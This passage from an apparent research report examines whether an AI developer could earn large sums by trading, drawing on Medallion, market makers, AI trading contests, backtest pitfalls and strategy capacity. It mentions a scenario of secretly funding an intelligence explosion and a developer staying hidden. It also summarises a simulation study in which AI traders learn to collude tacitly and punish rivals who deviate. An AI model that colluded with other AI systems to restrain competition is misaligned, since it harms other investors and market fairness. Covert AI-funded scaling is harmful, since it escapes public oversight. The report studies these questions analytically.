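In 2018, Medallion gained 76%, RIEF 8.5% and another of the outside funds 3.2%. The gap was widest in 2020, when Medallion again gained 76% and the outside funds had double-digit losses in their worst year ever. Between December 2020 and June 2021, clients withdrew or asked to withdraw $11.2 billion, more than a quarter of the outside funds' capital. Cornell told Institutional Investor that he did not know how the outside funds could have lost so much if Renaissance had a secret method.

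Zuckerman answered that the outside funds hold their positions longer and own smaller stocks that Medallion avoids. The arithmetic of many small bets supports his first point. A fund that forecasts one day ahead can bet the same capital again the next day, while a six-month forecast ties the capital up for half a year. A slow fund that was also right 50.75% of the time but made only 1,000 independent trades a year would lose money in about one year in three.

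Slow forecasts also seem to be less exclusive. In an August 2007 letter to RIEF's investors, Simons wrote that other hedge funds "undoubtedly shared" some of the fund's signals. That June, four of Renaissance's ten largest shareholdings were also among the ten largest at AQR, a rival firm. The Berk–Green model gives another reason to expect ordinary returns from RIEF, since the fund still accepted up to $1.5 billion of new money per month after Simons limited its growth in December 2006.

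Renaissance's owners also have an incentive to keep their best forecasts for the fund they own, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap this explains. Even if it explains much of the gap, Renaissance did not find a way to earn Medallion's returns on $25 billion, even with the same founder, computers and data.

### Cornell's puzzle and the replies

In a short paper in December 2019, Cornell called Medallion "the ultimate counterexample" to the claim that markets are efficient. He compared it with two other ways to invest $100 from 1988 to 2018. The American stock market would have turned the money into $1,910. An investor who knew in advance each month whether shares would beat safe government bills, and always held the better of the two, would have ended with $331,288. Medallion's hypothetical $398.7 million is about 1,200 times that. Cornell also checked whether the returns were a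 reward for taking well-known kinds of risk, and found no convincing explanation. He accepted that Renaissance might be better at trading than anyone else, but thought the size of the returns "stretches that explanation to the limit".

Medallion can outperform an imaginary investor with perfect foresight because it makes millions of slightly favourable trades with borrowed money, while the investor makes only one decision a month, 372 in total, and never borrows. This suggests that an AI trader could earn more from small advantages across thousands of securities than from certainty about the direction of the whole market.

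A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that Cornell had chosen the wrong comparison. High-speed trading is a technology business that needs little capital, so its profits look enormous as a percentage. He thought Medallion should be compared with firms such as Hudson River Trading, a computerized trading firm that accounted for 5% of all US stock trading in 2014. His objection is a good one, because a percentage return is a poor measure of a business that cannot use more capital. A profit of $6.6 billion a year is exceptional for a few hundred employees, but large banks earn more than that from trading.

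Campbell Harvey of Duke University gave three reasons for Medallion's success: very low trading costs, low staff turnover, which keeps ideas from reaching competitors, and the discipline to keep the fund small. Kenneth French of Dartmouth College said, "It appears that they're just better than the rest of us." In January 2020, Harvey said he expected rivals to work out Renaissance's methods eventually. Medallion gained 76% that year.

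Luck could explain 31 years of gains in a row, but not an average gain of 66% a year. If a fund has an even chance of gaining or losing each year, the chance of 31 straight gains is about one in two billion. Many investments rise more often than they fall, so the chance of a gain might be three in four each year, which makes the chance of 31 in a row about one in 7,500. There have been thousands of hedge funds, so one of them could have had such a run by luck. But it would normally have gained only 5% or 10% a year.

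Fraud is another possible explanation for returns that look too good. Bernard Madoff's fund reported steady profits that were invented. After it collapsed in 2008, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission examined Renaissance. They spent two years in its offices, according to Zuckerman, and Simons later said they found nothing.

### What the market makers earn

A market maker offers to buy a security at one price and to sell it at a slightly higher price. If it buys a share from one customer at $99.99 and sells it to another at $100.01 a few seconds later, it earns two cents without forecasting anything.

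Jane Street, a New York firm with about 3,500 employees, is now the largest of these firms. Its net trading revenue was $10.6 billion in 2023, according to The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024). In 2025 it was $39.6 billion, more than the $35.8 billion that JPMorgan Chase earned from trading, as Sen (2026) reported for Reuters. By mid-August 2026, Jane Street had taken in more than $40 billion that year, despite losing about $15 billion in July, according to Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade*.

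Citadel Securities, a market maker, is smaller but also growing. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026) gives its trading revenue as $9.7 billion in 2024 and $12.2 billion in 2025. Sing Tao's *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (2026) reports more than $15 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Hudson River Trading took in $12.3 billion in 2025, which brings the three firms' total for that year to about $64 billion.

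These sums include more than market making. Jane Street also holds positions for weeks or months, much as a hedge fund does, and owns stakes in private companies, including the AI developer Anthropic. It counts gains in the value of those stakes as trading revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, private investments added about $830 million, most of it from Anthropic, according to AllMind AI's *Jane Street's Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. Total trading revenue that quarter was $6.83 billion, according to GMT8 Press' *Jane Street and Castle Securities' annual trading revenue* (2025), so private investments made up about 12% of the total and everything else brought in about $6 billion.

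The share may have been larger in the following quarter, when revenue jumped to $15.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) mentions surging valuations of private stakes as one cause but gives no amount. Not all of the $39.6 billion should therefore be credited to good trading. Some of the trading profit is also in dispute, because India's market regulator has accused the firm of manipulating prices there.

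Trading revenue also overstates profit, because the firms still have to pay for staff, computers and interest on their debt. The available figures for full years are EBITDA, or earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (depreciation and amortisation are the gradual write-down of equipment and other assets). Some quarters also have figures for net income, which is what remains after all costs, including those four.

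| Firm and period | Trading revenue | Profit | Profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street, second quarter 2025 | $10.1 billion | $6.9 billion net income | 68% |
| Jane Street, all of 2025 | $39.6 billion | $31.2 billion EBITDA | 79% |
| Jane Street, first quarter 2026 | $16.1 billion | $10.3 billion net income | 64% |
| Citadel Securities, all of 2025 | $12.2 billion | $6.5 billion EBITDA | 53% |
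| Citadel Securities, second quarter 2026 | $7.3 billion | $3.3 billion net income | 45% |

Jane Street's profits in the table come from Capital Brief's *Jane Street beats JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs with record USD10.1b trading haul*, AllMind AI's *Jane Street Group posts record $39.6 billion trading revenue* and the newsletter Briefs (2026). Citadel Securities' quarterly figures come from Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* (2026). Nearly all of these numbers originally come from unnamed insiders or documents for lenders, because private trading firms publish few results.

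If Jane Street turned about 65% of its 2025 revenue into net income, as it did in the two quarters shown, it earned roughly $26 billion. Even if a third of that came from private stakes, the remaining $17 billion would be more than twice Medallion's $6.6 billion.

### Why market making grows further

Medallion profits mostly by forecasting prices, and its own orders push those prices against it. A market maker can wait for other traders' orders, so those traders pay much of the market impact. Suppose a large buyer pushes a share from $100 to $100.40, and the price then falls back to $100.20 over the following weeks. Whoever sold at $100.40 has gained 20 cents a share. The seller is often a market maker, which earns this money for being ready to trade when others want to, known as supplying liquidity.

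Their income can therefore grow with the amount that everyone else trades. Jane Street does this business in shares, bonds, options, commodities and currencies around the world. Market makers also earn more when prices are volatile, because customers trade more and accept a wider gap between the buying and selling prices. Citadel Securities' gross trading volume in the markets it covers reached $1.4 trillion in April 2025, during the turmoil over US tariffs, according to *Flow market-maker of the year*, a profile on Risk.net. That was 75% above the previous record, set in March 2023.

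A market maker's main risk is trading with a customer who knows more than it does. In Kyle's model, market makers lose to the insider exactly what they gain from noise traders. Real firms do better by paying brokers to send them the orders of ordinary savers, who seldom have inside knowledge. Citadel Securities paid $123.1 million for such orders in ordinary shares in the third quarter of 2025, according to Global Trading's *Citadel Securities, IMC paid US$420m for retail flows as options surged* (2025). Market makers paid an average of about 13 cents per hundred shares. Citadel Securities now handles more than a third of share trading by US individuals.

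This income is limited too, by how much other people trade and what they will pay to trade quickly. It can also shrink fast, as when Citadel Securities' revenue fell from $7.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to a little over $3.4 billion in the third. Multiplying a record quarter by four is therefore a poor way to estimate a normal year.

To earn such revenue, an AI developer would need agreements with brokers, fast connections to exchanges and enough capital to hold what its customers sell, in addition to its forecasts. Better forecasts would help it set prices and avoid losses to informed traders, but it would have to take the business from firms that already have the agreements, connections and capital. It would also have to deal openly with many brokers and institutions, so market making is a poor choice for a developer that wants to stay hidden.

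### High-Flyer and DeepSeek

High-Flyer, a quantitative fund manager in Hangzhou, has already funded a leading AI developer. Liang Wenfeng and his partners started the firm in the mid-2010s and used machine learning to trade Chinese shares. Unlike Medallion, it invested money for clients, and by 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion). Late that year it stopped accepting new money and apologised to clients for its largest losses up to then, and its assets then shrank.

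High-Flyer spent about 1 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million, on a computing cluster with around 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It bought the chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. In 2023, Liang founded DeepSeek with High-Flyer's money, and its researchers could use these chips from the start. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million in rented computing time. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips.

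Fees from a fund of High-Flyer's size can cover costs on this scale. At the hedge fund industry's usual rates of 2% of assets and 20% of profits, a manager with $10 billion whose funds gain 20% in a year collects about $600 million. The secret intelligence explosion described on the Effective Altruism Forum would cost much more, $10–100 billion in its main scenario. Medallion would take about a year and a half to make $10 billion in profits before fees, while High-Flyer would need more than sixteen years to collect that much if its fees were $600 million a year.

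## How well does AI trade now, and how long would an edge last against rivals?

Renaissance and High-Flyer trade with programs that learn from market data. A large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude learns mainly from text, and it can trade only if someone gives it live prices, connects it to an exchange and asks it what to buy. In public tests since 2025, language models have mostly lost money or trailed the market. These tests are short and noisy, and they exclude any model that its owner is secretly using to trade.

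### Live contests

The start-up Nof1 runs the best-known contest, Alpha Arena, in which language models trade real money without human help. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) gives the results of the contest's first two rounds. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues' *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which customers of their company funded 3,505 AI-run accounts with real cryptocurrency. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) covers ten models that traded on live currency prices.

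| Test | Money | Period | Costs counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrency | $10,000 for each of 6 models | 17 days, autumn 2025 | Real fees | Two gained 5% and 22%; four lost 31% to 63% |
| Alpha Arena, US technology shares | $10,000 in each of 32 accounts | About two weeks, late 2025 | Real fees | 6 of 32 made a profit; the total fell by about a third |
| Barton and colleagues, small cryptocurrencies | 4,984 ether in 3,505 accounts | 21 days, early 2026 | 2.3% per trade | 16% made a profit; the median account lost half its money |
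| HKU Business School, mainly currencies | $100,000 for each of 10 models | Six weeks, spring 2026 | Not stated | From a 9.9% gain to a 15.1% loss |

None of these results is compared with an index. The fees in the third test were also extremely high. At 2.3% per trade, an account that traded all its money 30 times would lose about half of it even if prices never moved.

Barton and colleagues' later trial is more informative because it compares AI with people. From June to August 2026, language models traded cryptocurrency futures at live prices, mostly in simulated accounts of $10,000. Over four days in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, against 50% for a sample of individual traders from the same exchange's leaderboard, which may have favoured successful traders. The models' accounts had lost $217,000 by late July. They would have lost $148,000 without fees, so most of the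 loss came from bad trades.

Many of these losses came from managing positions poorly. The models typically used fivefold leverage whether the market was calm or volatile. At some point within a day, 43% of their positions were up by 3% or more, but about half of those ended in a loss. Trading too often was also common. In one Alpha Arena contest, Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418 trades, while the winner, Grok 4.20, made 158 under the same instructions.

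A blogger compared 11 such contests and found at least one profitable model in each, but the median model made money in only two (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). With many models in a contest, at least one is likely to make money by luck.

The sums are too small to show how much money any of these models could manage. Grok's winning account gained 34.6%, or about $3,460, and the best currency trader gained about $9,900. Orders of that size hardly move the price of a large company's shares or a major currency, so even a real edge at $10,000 would be weak evidence that the same trades would work with $10 million.

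Whether more capable models also trade better matters a great deal for the AI-lead proposal. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) and *AI-Trader* (2025) both found that strength on ordinary AI tests did not carry over to live trading, and HKU Business School reached the same view. When Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 trading situations, they could not distinguish the models by the quality of their decisions. But tests this short would reveal only large differences in skill, so these results are only weak evidence that capability doesn't help.

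### Why backtests mislead

Live results take a long time to collect, so researchers usually test a strategy on past prices, in a **backtest**. If the strategy uses information that became known only after a simulated trade, the result has **look-ahead bias**. This bias is hard to avoid with language models because their training text describes past events. A model tested on March 2020 may have learned from that text that shares crashed that month and then recovered.

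In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) measured this memory directly by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual American shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance.

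Researchers can reduce the problem by hiding names and dates. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model only price data on Chinese companies. With the real stock codes visible, it recommended one company as a "defensive blue-chip". When they replaced the codes with invented ones and left the numbers unchanged, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

Many backtests also leak future information by matching headlines to prices by date, which treats a headline from 4:05 p.m. as known at the 4:00 close. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and sells it short after bad news. The rule seemed to earn 0.32% per trade when he matched by date, but it lost 0.067% per trade when he used the time of publication and traded at the next morning's opening price.

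The choice of shares can also let information about the future into a test. Wang's test used 56 companies that are large today. An investor who held equal amounts of all 56 in 2020 would have gained 40.1%, against 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, because companies that are large today are often ones whose shares rose.

These problems affect most of the published research. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found none that fully documented when its information became available, what its models might remember, or what its trades would have cost. Among ten studies with real market prices and clear dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year.

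### Backtests that control for memory and luck

Zhu and colleagues tried to fix these faults, as did Wang. Both also worked out how much of each return came from the market as a whole and from common investing styles, such as buying recent winners, because a portfolio of risky shares does well in a rising market even if it was picked at random. The rest of the return is the edge from choosing the right shares.

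Zhu and colleagues gave ten leading models 1 million yuan (about $140,000) each to invest in large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. They charged 0.05% on purchases and 0.15% on sales. The CSI 300, the index of those companies, rose 36.9%. Five models beat it, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85.3%.

But almost all of that came from exposure. Qwen's choice of individual shares contributed −0.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on this measure, at +0.2%, and the other nine models were all negative. Conventional machine-learning programs, which took between five minutes and four hours to train on a single chip, also did well. The best of 18 gained 86.6%, and its largest fall was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen.

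Qwen's portfolio could probably have held much more money. It was about as diversified as a portfolio of 200 equal holdings, and it turned over about 32 times a year. With $1 billion, it would have traded roughly $130 million a day, or less than $1 million per company, which is a small amount for companies of this size. But an investor could have bought the same exposure without a language model.

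Wang made 91 runs with six small and mid-size models. In each run, a model started with $100,000 and chose once a week among the 56 American companies. Wang deducted fees and the cost of market impact, which he estimated with the square-root law. From January to November 2026, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while the S&P 500 fund gained 12.1%. Across all runs, including those set in 2020 and 2022, the average edge was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to +0.1%.

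The models read the news, but it did not help them. Two of them did about as well when Wang removed the headlines or replaced each company's headlines with another company's. In the 2020 crash, the models on average had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak and 14% at the bottom, and by the end of June they had bought back only some of the shares they had sold.

Wang capped each order at 1% of a day's volume. For a share that trades $1 billion a day, the cap is $10 million, so a portfolio of ten such shares could have held around $100 million, but the models had no edge to trade on.

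Two runs that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. An edge estimated from a single year's run also has a standard error of about 7.2 points, so a researcher would need about 50 years of such data from one account to detect an edge of 2% a year. Wang's average over many runs is more precise and makes a useful edge unlikely for these six models on this task, though a stronger model, or one trained to trade, could still have a useful edge.

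The most impressive recent result is in *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026), where a practice account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, while the S&P 500 fund gained 14.4%. But the system was running on its fallback settings, so it traded by fixed rules that favour rising shares, not by a language model's live decisions. Options don't look any easier, since the typical return in *LiveOption* (2026) was negative in every task.

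### What funds and trading firms report

Professional investors use language models mostly for research. ThinkAdvisor describes hedge funds using them to draft memos and quantitative firms using them to process news, but people still make the decisions when real money is at stake. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that language models "can't really make money by themselves" without a lot of supporting software and data.

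Intelligent Alpha, which runs a fund on language models' choices, reports better results on a narrower task. It says ChatGPT correctly forecast the direction of companies' earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. That figure isn't comparable to the 50.75% at which Medallion reportedly makes its billions, because a correct earnings forecast makes money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

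Bridgewater, one of the world's largest hedge fund firms, opened a fund in July 2024 that relies mainly on machine learning. The fund opened with about $2 billion, far more than any public contest has handled, but a new fund's size reflects investors' confidence, not its edge. *桥水改革初见成效，旗舰基金创历史佳绩，两大长期股东却折价离场* reports that Bridgewater's main fund, Pure Alpha, gained 34% in 2025. The firm had spent more on AI, but it had also reorganised its teams and deliberately shrunk the fund, which had become too big to profit from brief opportunities, so outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed. The hedge fund Situational Awareness is not a test of AI trading either, because its edge was human judgement about AI.

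The public record probably makes AI look worse at trading than it is. Jim Moran, the blogger who compared the 11 contests, expects the same models to do better inside a top hedge fund, where they would have the fund's research and cheaper trading. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Good results may be missing from the public record because firms keep them secret, or because there are none.

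### What happens when a second trader has the same forecast

Suppose a developer does gain an edge. In Kyle's model, a single insider trades slowly, because buying too much today raises tomorrow's price. In *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992) modeled several insiders with the same information. Each expects the others to buy any shares it leaves, so none gains by waiting and they all trade quickly.

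The earlier example from Kyle's model, with the same total noise trading now spread over ten rounds, shows how much difference one rival makes. Solving Holden and Subrahmanyam's equations gives the share of the private information that the price already reflects:

| After round | One informed trader | Two informed traders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 47% |
| 3 | 25% | 85% |
| 5 | 42% | 96% |
| 10 | 89% | 99.9% |

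The lone trader expects to earn about $2.5 million over the ten rounds. The two rivals expect about $1.6 million between them, or $820,000 each. When trading is more frequent, with 100 rounds instead of ten, the lone trader's profit gets closer to $3 million, but the rivals' combined profit falls to about $550,000. The rivals' profit falls to zero as trading becomes continuous. A developer with a lead would therefore lose most of its profit from a forecast as soon as one equally good rival had the same forecast.

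The result depends on rivals knowing exactly the same thing. Foster and Viswanathan (1996) showed that traders with different information compete less fiercely, because each still knows something the others don't. Copies of a single model are probably close to the worst case. In Barton and colleagues' first trial, every account used the same Qwen model, and 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within one hour. But different models given identical instructions often make very different trades.

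### How fast real edges have faded

Published trading strategies show how returns fall in real markets as knowledge spreads. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 characteristics of American shares that academics had found to predict returns. Compared with the period the academics had studied, the strategies' returns were 26% lower between the end of that period and publication, and 58% lower after publication. Luck in the original findings can explain at most the 26% drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

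Under the square-root law, the most a trader can earn from an opportunity is proportional to the cube of the edge. If the edge falls by 58%, to 42% of its former size, the maximum profit falls to about 7% of what it was.

Not every edge fades, though. Jacobs and Müller (2020) examined 241 such strategies in 39 countries and found a reliable decline in returns after publication only in the United States. McLean and Pontiff found that more of the return survived in shares that are risky and hard to trade. An edge therefore lasts longest where trading is expensive, which is also where traders can invest the least money.

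The closest precedent for an AI edge is *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, which Lopez-Lira and Tang first released in 2023. They asked OpenAI's models whether each news headline was good or bad for a company's share price, then simulated buying after good news and selling short after bad news. The headlines began in October 2021, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the price moves that followed. GPT-4's answers predicted how prices moved over the following day, especially for small companies and bad news.

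The profits shrank as more people used such models. Lopez-Lira and Tang measured them by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the strategy's volatility. A good fund might manage a ratio of 1 over many years. The ratio for GPT-4 was 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021, 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. The spread of ChatGPT cannot explain the drop from 2021 to 2022, because OpenAI released it only at the end of November 2022.

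Even at its best, this edge would not have earned much money. Suppose a small company's shares trade $5 million a day with a daily volatility of 5%, and the headline gives an edge of 0.5%. With c = 0.7, the most profitable trade is about $102,000 and earns $170. A hundred such trades every trading day would earn about $4 million a year.

### How long rivals would need to catch up

Rivals can trade on equal terms once they have an equally good model. The slowest could wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier, using different measures, it had estimated the gap at about a year. Abramovitch's guess of around six months falls between these estimates.

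Other leading labs could catch up sooner than that. Trading firms might not need to catch up in areas where their own specialised programs are already better, as the results of the cheap models in Zhu and colleagues' test suggest.

A rival that gets a similar model must still connect it to data, test it and risk money on it. The headline strategy was still profitable on paper more than a year after ChatGPT came out, although anyone could have tried it. An edge that depends on a better general model might therefore last for the months it takes rivals to get a similar one, then fade over another year or so. This estimate rests on a single strategy, and rivals would move faster if they knew how much money was at stake. Firms that already trade with AI could switch models in days.

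A developer that keeps improving its AI could also stay ahead. If rivals are always three months behind, the developer has a better model by the time they match its current one. Forecasts lose their value once rivals can make them too, but the newer model can make forecasts that rivals' models can't. The developer's income would then depend on how much each new model adds to what rivals already know. In Shimao's simulation, some of the benefit of a better model remained even after it had spread widely.

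### Could AI traders avoid competing?

All this assumes that rivals compete, but Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that simple AI traders can learn not to compete. Their simulated market extends Kyle's model. Several traders who know an asset's true value trade it repeatedly, alongside noise traders and investors who respond to the price but ignore information about value. A market maker sets the price, balancing the cost of holding the asset against pricing errors.

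The informed traders use Q-learning, which learns by trial and error. Each trader keeps a table of estimates of how much every possible order will earn in every situation. The trader usually places the order with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table with the result. The traders see only the previous period's price and value, and they cannot communicate. Even so, they learn to place smaller orders than they would under competition, and so earn more.

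In Kyle's one-period example, two traders earn more if both place smaller orders. A share priced at $100 is worth $103, and every million shares of buying raises the price by $1.50. If the traders compete, each buys about 667,000 shares and earns about $667,000. If both hold back to 500,000 shares, each earns $750,000 because the price rises less. But if only one holds back, the other can buy 750,000 shares and earn about $844,000, so each is tempted to cheat.

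In some markets, the AI traders resist this temptation because cheating is punished. If the price moves further than their usual restrained orders would explain, they all start trading aggressively, and everyone's profit falls. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence". It works only if noise trading is light and prices are not already very accurate. In the example, cheating raises the price by an extra 37.5 cents, but random orders typically move it by $1.50, so nobody could detect cheating from one price.

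With more noise or more accurate prices, the traders hold back for another reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a trader places a large order and loses money because noise traders happened to push the price the wrong way. It then rates large orders as bad and seldom tries them again, so it doesn't get the results that would correct the rating. If a large order happens to do unusually well, the trader repeats it and soon learns its true average profit. Because only the overestimates get corrected, all the traders end up trading too little.

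Either way, prices reflect less of what the informed traders know, mispricing grows, and trading becomes more expensive for others. If real AI traders behaved like this, an edge would last longer after rivals arrived than it does in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI traders would collude in real markets. Dou and colleagues present their simulations as a proof of concept. Collusion in which traders avoid large orders requires all of them to use equally naive algorithms, and a more capable rival would place those orders. Collusion enforced by punishment weakens as the number of informed traders grows, and large markets have many. A developer with a real lead would also have no equal to collude with.

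Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, also question the learning method. A table sorts prices and orders into a limited number of steps, which can distort what a trader learns about returns that vary smoothly. They used neural networks instead, in a simulated market whose ordinary investors behave like those in data on ten American shares. Each AI trader must learn from experience which returns are predictable and how far its own orders move the price. Its inputs leave out past trades, so it cannot punish rivals and collude.

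Gufler and colleagues compared these traders with ideal ones that understand the market perfectly. The AI traders learned the right general behaviour, including taking smaller relative positions as their wealth grew. But they did worse when many learned at once, because each one's experiments moved the price and made it harder for the others to see what worked. They cut their relative positions too little as their wealth grew and expanded them too much as competition increased. They earned less than the ideal traders and left more of the predictable returns in the market.

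A real firm would train its models mostly on past data before letting them trade, so it would experiment much less in the live market. But Gufler and colleagues warn that backtests can overstate profits because past prices do not react to the firm's orders or to its rivals' new models. Rivals misled by their backtests would leave some profit for a developer with better AI, even after they began trading on similar forecasts.

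## How much could a single trader take from all markets in a year?

Nobody has measured how much a trader with better forecasts than anyone else could earn across all markets. Researchers have measured some smaller sums, such as the value of being fastest and how much capital well-known strategies can absorb. Together with the profits of existing firms, these suggest that a trader as good as today's best could earn roughly $7–24 billion a year. A much better trader might earn more, but probably from slow bets that need hundreds of billions of dollars in capital.

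### Races between fast traders

When news changes what a share is worth, orders at the old price stay in the order book for a moment. Fast firms race to trade against these orders while the people who placed them try to cancel. Ordinary market data show only who won. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) also identifies who lost, because it uses the messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data contain 2.2 billion messages, covering the shares in the FTSE 350 index on 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

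Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute in the shares of each of the hundred largest companies. The average race was worth only half a tick (the smallest possible price change), but together the races cost investors about 0.005% of the value of all trading. The researchers estimate that races in all the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year, which is 0.005% of $100 trillion in trading.

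This figure extrapolates from 43 days of British data to the whole world, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. An AI lead would also do little to win these races, because the fastest connection wins and a large AI model is slow to answer. Six firms already account for more than 80% of all wins and losses in them.

### Known patterns in share returns

Some kinds of shares have long earned more than others. Shares in small companies have beaten those in large ones. "Value" shares, which are cheap relative to the company's assets, have beaten expensive ones. Shares that rose over the past year have gone on to beat those that fell, a pattern called momentum. A fund can profit from such a pattern by buying the kind that has earned more and selling the other short.

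Novy-Marx and Velikov (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs*, estimated how much new capital 19 such strategies could absorb in the United States before the last trader to get in and out stopped making money. Their rough formula is

capacity = M × αs / (eT)

M is the value of the whole stock market, and α is the fraction of it that the strategy buys or sells short. s is the strategy's monthly return after paying the gap between buying and selling prices, and T is its monthly turnover. e is the percentage by which a company's share price rises on the day someone buys 1% of the company. For a momentum strategy designed to save on trading, α is 7%, s is 0.85%, T is 38% and e is 6.53. With M at $20 trillion, the capacity is $4.8 billion.

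*Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Frazzini, Israel and Moskowitz, 2012) gives much higher figures for some of the same strategies, based on nearly $1 trillion of real trades by a large money manager. *How Trading Costs Erode Factor Returns* (Advisor Perspectives, 2019) names the manager as AQR.

| Strategy | Novy-Marx and Velikov, US | Frazzini and colleagues, US | Frazzini and colleagues, worldwide |
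|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies | $169 billion | $103 billion | $156 billion |
| Value | $51 billion | $83 billion | $190 billion |
| Momentum | $5.8 billion | $52 billion | $89 billion |
| Betting that last month's price moves will reverse | $0.5 billion (best version) | $9.5 billion | $13 billion |

The two teams disagree most about strategies that trade often, because they disagree about the cost of trading. Novy-Marx and Velikov estimated market impact from everyone's orders, including those of traders in a hurry. AQR trades patiently, and Frazzini and colleagues found that it paid about a tenth of what earlier researchers had assumed. Novy-Marx and Velikov also assumed that impact is proportional to the size of an order, while in AQR's data it depends mostly on the square root of the size. The two methods give similar costs for an order of about 10% of a day's volume, but the proportional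 method gives much higher costs for larger orders.

Frazzini and colleagues define capacity as the size at which trading costs use up a fund's entire return. Novy-Marx and Velikov measured something closer to the size at which another dollar stops being worth investing. Under the square-root law, the first size is 2.25 times the second.

Novy-Marx and Velikov object that traders place larger orders when trading is cheap, which makes large orders look cheaper than they are. Frazzini and colleagues had checked for this using only the first trades AQR made with new clients' money, when it had little choice about what to buy, and found the same costs. The Tokyo evidence also supports the square-root rule for ordinary orders. But AQR's orders were mostly below 5% of a day's volume and never above 13%, so the largest capacity estimates are extrapolations. Frazzini and Israel also worked for AQR,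 which runs such strategies for clients, and Moskowitz was a paid consultant there.

Other estimates for momentum are even further apart. *Stock Market Liquidity and the Trading Costs of Asset Pricing Anomalies* (Brière, Lehalle and colleagues, 2020) puts its capacity at $310 million. Ratcliffe, Miranda and Ang put it at $65 billion, according to Quantpedia's *What is the Capacity of Smart Beta Strategies*.

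A fund as large as the capacities Frazzini and colleagues give would make no profit after trading costs. Under the square-root law, a fund earns the most at four-ninths of that size, where trading costs take two-thirds of its return. For momentum in the United States, that is $23 billion. The strategy returns about 7.9% a year before costs, so the fund would keep about 2.6%, or $600 million. The same calculation for all four strategies worldwide, using their American returns, gives about $3 billion a year. Frazzini and colleagues also redesigned the strategies to trade less, which raised the worldwide capacities to as much as $1.8 trillion for small companies. With those capacities, the total is about $13 billion a year.

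Both totals are probably too high, because these patterns are now well known. *Accounting for the Anomaly Zoo* (2019) examined 120 published patterns and found that, after publication and trading costs, even carefully designed versions earned only 0.48% to 1.56% a year on average. If returns have fallen by the 58% that McLean and Pontiff measured, the cube rule for profit reduces $3 billion to about $0.2 billion and $13 billion to about $1 billion. Some of what remains may be a normal reward for risk. An AI developer could hardly cover its costs by trading on these patterns.

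### What professional investors earn

Hedge funds made a record $543 billion for their investors after fees in 2025, according to LCH Investments figures in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Top 20 Hedge Funds Earn $115B In 2025*. The 20 most successful managers made $115.8 billion of that. The British firm TCI made $18.9 billion, the largest yearly gain by any hedge fund firm, Institutional Investor reported. The previous record was Citadel's $16 billion in 2022, according to *This U.K. firm chalked up the biggest hedge-fund profit ever last year* (Rimmer, 2026).

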